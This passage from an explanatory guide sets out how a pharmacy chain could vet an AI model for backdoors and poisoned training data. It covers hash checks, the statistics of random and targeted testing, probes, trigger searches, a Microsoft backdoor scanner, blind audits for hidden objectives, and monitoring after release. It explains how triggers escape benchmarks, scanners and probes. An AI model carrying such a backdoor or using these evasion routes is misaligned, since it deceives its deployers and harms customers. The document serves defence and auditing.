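| Part | What the chain can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
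| Base model it downloads | Whether the file's hash matches the one the developer published, and whether the file contains malware | The pretraining text and the training code |
| Model it uses through another company's service | The version number, and what the contract promises about changes | Almost everything else |
| Fine-tuning data | Who supplied each example, and what it says | That the suppliers wrote the examples themselves, and that harmless-looking ones have no odd effects |
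| Adapter from outside | Who published it, and whether its hash matches | The data and methods behind it |

A matching hash shows that the chain has the file the developer published, but not that the file is sound. The hash is still worth checking, because an attacker can tamper with a model without having taken part in its original training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, describes an attack in which someone retrains a finished model to add a backdoor. Even a model trained on clean data may not be sound, because an attacker can make it worse at recognising chosen categories by manipulating the random numbers used in training, another attack that NIST describes. NIST calls protection against this kind of tampering by suppliers a critical open problem.

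Model files can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends standard malware scanning as the first defence. These scans look for harmful code, so they won't find a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

Adapters need particular care because a downloaded one may contain a backdoor. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another. A supplier's assurance that it screened its training data is therefore little evidence that an adapter someone added later is safe. If the chain can't find out who made an adapter, it should train its own on examples it has checked.

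The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published the main official guidance on securing AI data in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages organizations, including federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, to review it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance focuses on the risks of weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes less like the data it was built on, as when a pharmacy adds services that the system's training examples don't cover. The guidance and the NIST taxonomy predate most of the experiments on planted pretraining text, so a builder who follows them has met only a minimum standard.

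If the chain is considering one of the few models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, it could search that data for its own name. But the search won't find a backdoor unrelated to the chain.

### Testing behaviour

The approver should decide which errors count as serious, and how many are acceptable, before seeing any results. The tests should include off-topic and harmful requests, questions unrelated to the narrow training to show whether it has changed the model's other behavior, and a large random sample of real customer requests.

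Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

If the assistant makes no serious errors in 3,000 trials, the approver can say with 95% confidence that its serious error rate is below 0.1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise that limit to about 0.16%. If the assistant answers 10,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten serious errors.

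This limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Asking 30 questions 100 times each covers only 30 situations, far fewer than asking 3,000 different questions. Last winter's messages may not represent this summer's, and a sample of typed questions won't represent customers who paste in whole letters.

#### Why random tests miss backdoors

Random tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the probability that 10,000 random prompts include it is

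1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

| Random trials, all without error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the trials included a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The figures in the middle column are correct even for a backdoored model. A backdoor that activates once in a million ordinary requests causes a tiny error rate on those requests. But an attacker can type the trigger as often as they like, so its rarity in ordinary messages doesn't limit the harm.

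Standard benchmarks don't reveal poisoning either. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned and clean models scored nearly the same. After fine-tuning, the largest poisoned models chose the right first token of a computer command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models took the planted action in at most 0.06% of tries.

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, may be more sensitive to backdoors than other benchmarks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into roughly 800 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA moved by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative about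 a topic or person. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts, but this requires a clean model trained in the same way, which an approver who downloads a finished model seldom has.

#### Testing particular fears

An approver can do better by listing the planted behaviours that would matter most and the cues that might trigger them. For the pharmacy, the behaviours might include pushing one brand of vitamins, disparaging generic medicines and giving a wrong dose. The cues might include product names, branch names, dates, languages and the format of a pasted letter.

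Suppose the chain sells 200 products and asks 50 questions about each. That takes 10,000 prompts, as many as in the random test, but every product name appears at least 50 times. If one name made the assistant disparage the product in 10% of answers, the chance of seeing this at least once in 50 answers would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%.

The list needn't contain the exact cue. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to a US politician, and the names of other US politicians also set it off, in up to 97% of tests. But targeted testing finds only the triggers someone thought to look for, and nobody will think of an arbitrary string of characters or some stranger kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. The chain should therefore repeat the tests after every change to the model, including its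 own fine-tuning, and test the finished combination of base model and adapter.

### Examining the model and its training data

#### Tracing a bad answer

If a test produces a bad answer, the approver should first ask the question again without the retrieved documents. If the error disappears, one of the documents probably caused it, and staff can correct that document. If the error remains, it may come from the training data. Data attribution means tracing a model's output to the training examples behind it. NIST calls tracing a detected attack to its source in the training set "poison forensics".

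One approach compares gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the bad answer and h the gradient of the loss on one training example. A training step on the example moves the parameters by minus the step size times h, so

change in loss on the bad answer ≈ −step size × (g · h)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of its loss on the bad answer, g, is (2, −1). For a training example whose gradient, h, is (1.5, −1), g · h is 4. With a step size of 0.01, training on that example lowers the loss on the bad answer by about 0.04, which makes the bad answer more likely. For an example with the gradient (0.5, 1), the product is zero, so training on it has no effect on that loss. Software can rank all the training examples this way, and a person can then read the ones at the top.

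This requires the model's weights and its training data, and preferably copies of the model saved during training, because the gradients change as the model learns. The pharmacy chain could do it for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but doing it for trillions of tokens of pretraining text would be extremely expensive, even if the developer released the text. The formula also only approximates the effect of a single small training step. To confirm a suspicion, the chain should remove the top-ranked examples, fine-tune the model again and see whether the bad answer goes away.

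Attribution starts from a bad answer, so it can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Checking the data beforehand doesn't always prevent the problem either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned data survived filtering.

#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as the gate tested by Yunis and colleagues did. The simplest kind uses a direction, found like a steering vector by comparing texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the speaker intends harm. It measures how far the activity on a new prompt lies along that direction:

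score = activity · direction

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Some probes used general pairs of texts that contained no information about the trigger.

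A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still miss triggered requests and raise false alarms in daily use. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered requests form bell curves of equal width. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of normal requests, the probe would catch 83% of the triggered ones. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would lower that to 58%. At 10,000 requests a month, the pharmacy would get about 100 false alarms with the first threshold and about ten with the second.

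Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that detection methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. A probe can be trained without any knowledge of the trigger, but even a well-trained probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring an assistant after release than for approving it beforehand. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell a model as a service usually don't give their customers.

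A tester who can detect a trigger may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Features in the models' activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing some other features did suppress the switch. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, and a probe that works on their models may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor designed to evade it.

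#### Searching for the trigger

An approver with access to the weights can also search for the trigger directly. Trying every possibility is practical only for the shortest triggers, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 triggers of one token, about a billion of two and about 33 trillion of three.

Hughes and colleagues tested several ways of narrowing the search for a backdoor's trigger. They assumed the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to fear, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three of the methods used gradients to replace tokens in a prompt, step by step, with ones that made the feared behaviour more likely. None of the three ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

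A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list, and they placed every token where the trigger had appeared in training. The result shows that a working trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but it doesn't show that a defender would think of trying it. Testing single tokens already takes 3.6 million answers per model, and pairs drawn from these tokens would give 576 million candidates.

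Tokens other than the trigger can also score high. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model, a typical token unrelated to the backdoor still produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 4B model, 344 other tokens ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false positives with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly the model's usual behaviour, such as refusing, depends on its parameters for a given input. This dependence tended to drop sharply for planted triggers. They also point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A pharmacy should reject such a model whether or not someone tampered with it.

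#### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft doesn't need a list of candidates, because it gets them from the model. Backdoored models seem to memorise the planted examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes planted examples, with the trigger in them.
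2. It picks out strings of characters that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the question pay unusually little attention to the added piece, the model's next tokens become unusually predictable, and the answer differs from the normal one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

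The researchers tested this method on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply after the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. An exact match with the trigger often wasn't necessary, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

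The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, so an alarm should lead to further investigation. A scan that finds nothing is useful but limited evidence. If the approver thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind tested, a scan that finds nothing, from a scanner that catches 41 out of 47, would reduce that chance to about 0.7%.

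That reduction doesn't apply to other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The final step compared the wording of replies for one kind of backdoor and counted security flaws for the other, so someone worried about a subtle preference for one brand would have to design a new measure. An attacker could also train the backdoor to ignore partial triggers, or use a trigger that isn't a fixed string. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the chain can't run it on a model it uses through another company's service.

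*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a series of novels. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers used only one setting and short outputs, so they did not test the complete scanner. But the result suggests that a trigger may be less likely to appear in a model's output when it is a theme rather than a fixed string.

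Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knew the bad action, and they searched for changes in the model's activity that would produce it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

#### Blind audits

A scanner's developers know which models have backdoors, which can influence how they design and adjust the test. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other people try to discover the goal without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Auditors can have different kinds of access, from conversations with the model to its weights and training data, so a blind audit can also show which kind helps most.

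Draganov and colleagues tested automated audits on models with a planted preference for a politician. In one method, one model asked the tested model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and another judged whether the answers seemed odd. The judge flagged 100% of the tests on models with the preference, but also 30% of those on a clean model. If one model in ten had such a preference and these rates held, 73% of the flagged models would be clean.

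Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another reviews the conversation, barely distinguished the altered models from the clean one. A third method, which starts an answer with a phrase about the model's loyalties and lets the model finish it, gave mixed results. Direct questions and unfinished answers both did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

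The pharmacy chain can run a small blind audit of its own. One employee fine-tunes a spare copy of the assistant to favour a certain brand, then gives the usual testers that copy and a normal one without saying which is which. If the testers can identify the altered copy, the chain's tests work for a preference of that kind and strength; if they can't, the tests are too weak. The audit requires one extra round of fine-tuning, and the chain must delete the altered copy afterwards so that it never reaches customers.

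### Deciding what to permit

The approver now has a list of specific doubts, and each calls for a different safeguard.

| Doubt | Safeguard for the pharmacy's assistant | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who made an adapter or a batch of examples | Leave it out, or replace it with examples that staff have checked | Staff time, and perhaps a less capable assistant |
| Nobody outside the developer knows what was in the pretraining text | Let the assistant read branch pages but not customer records, and give it no power to change orders | Customers need staff for more tasks |
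| An error rate of up to 0.1% is acceptable for opening hours but not for doses | Have a pharmacist approve every answer about medicines | Customers wait, and a tired pharmacist may approve without reading |
| A hidden trigger may have escaped every test | Enforce the limits on actions in ordinary software, and monitor conversations after release | Limits don't stop bad advice, and monitoring finds it only afterwards |
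| The company that supplies the model may change it | Fix the version by contract, and repeat the tests before accepting a new one | The chain gets improvements later |

Limiting the assistant's permissions is the most reliable of these safeguards, and it protects against backdoors and ordinary mistakes as well as planted web pages. The approver can also grant permissions gradually. The assistant might start by answering questions about opening hours at a few branches, then take on delivery questions after several months without a serious error.

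#### Monitoring after release

Staff can't read every conversation, and reading a small random sample finds rare errors slowly. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations a month contain a serious error and staff read 2% of them. The chance that they see at least one of the errors in a given month is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

After six months it is still only about 70%, so staff should also read the conversations most likely to contain serious errors, such as those that mention a dose, recommend a brand or end with a complaint. Software can find these by searching for certain words, and it can compare brand recommendations from week to week. A sudden rise in recommendations for one brand might mean that someone is using a trigger, or just that the chain has started a promotion.

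The chain shouldn't retrain the assistant automatically on these conversations. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw it within 24 hours, after users poisoned it through their conversations. NIST points out that attackers in cases like this relied on systems continuing to learn after release. A staff member should approve each conversation before it goes into the training data, then repeat the original tests on the retrained model.

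#### Withdrawing the model

The chain needs a way to switch the assistant off within minutes. One named person on each shift should be authorised to do it without waiting for proof of an attack. While it is off, customers can use a fixed menu of answers or phone a branch. Staff should practise switching it off before release, because an untested fallback may not work.

The chain should also keep the previous version of the assistant, with its test results, so it can revert if necessary. Reverting helps if a recent change caused the problem, but not if both versions share a faulty base model. The chain should save the conversations, the retrieved passages and the version number before changing anything, because investigators will need them to trace the cause.

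Replacing a suspect model is usually safer than repairing it. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads cut one kind of backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general exam. When the researchers deleted 90% of the parts, a backdoor that made answers negative became more active, and the exam score fell to the level of guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents*, in which training a model on known failures made its backdoors harder to detect. If the pharmacy can't find the cause of a dangerous answer, it should change to a base model from another developer and start the approval again.
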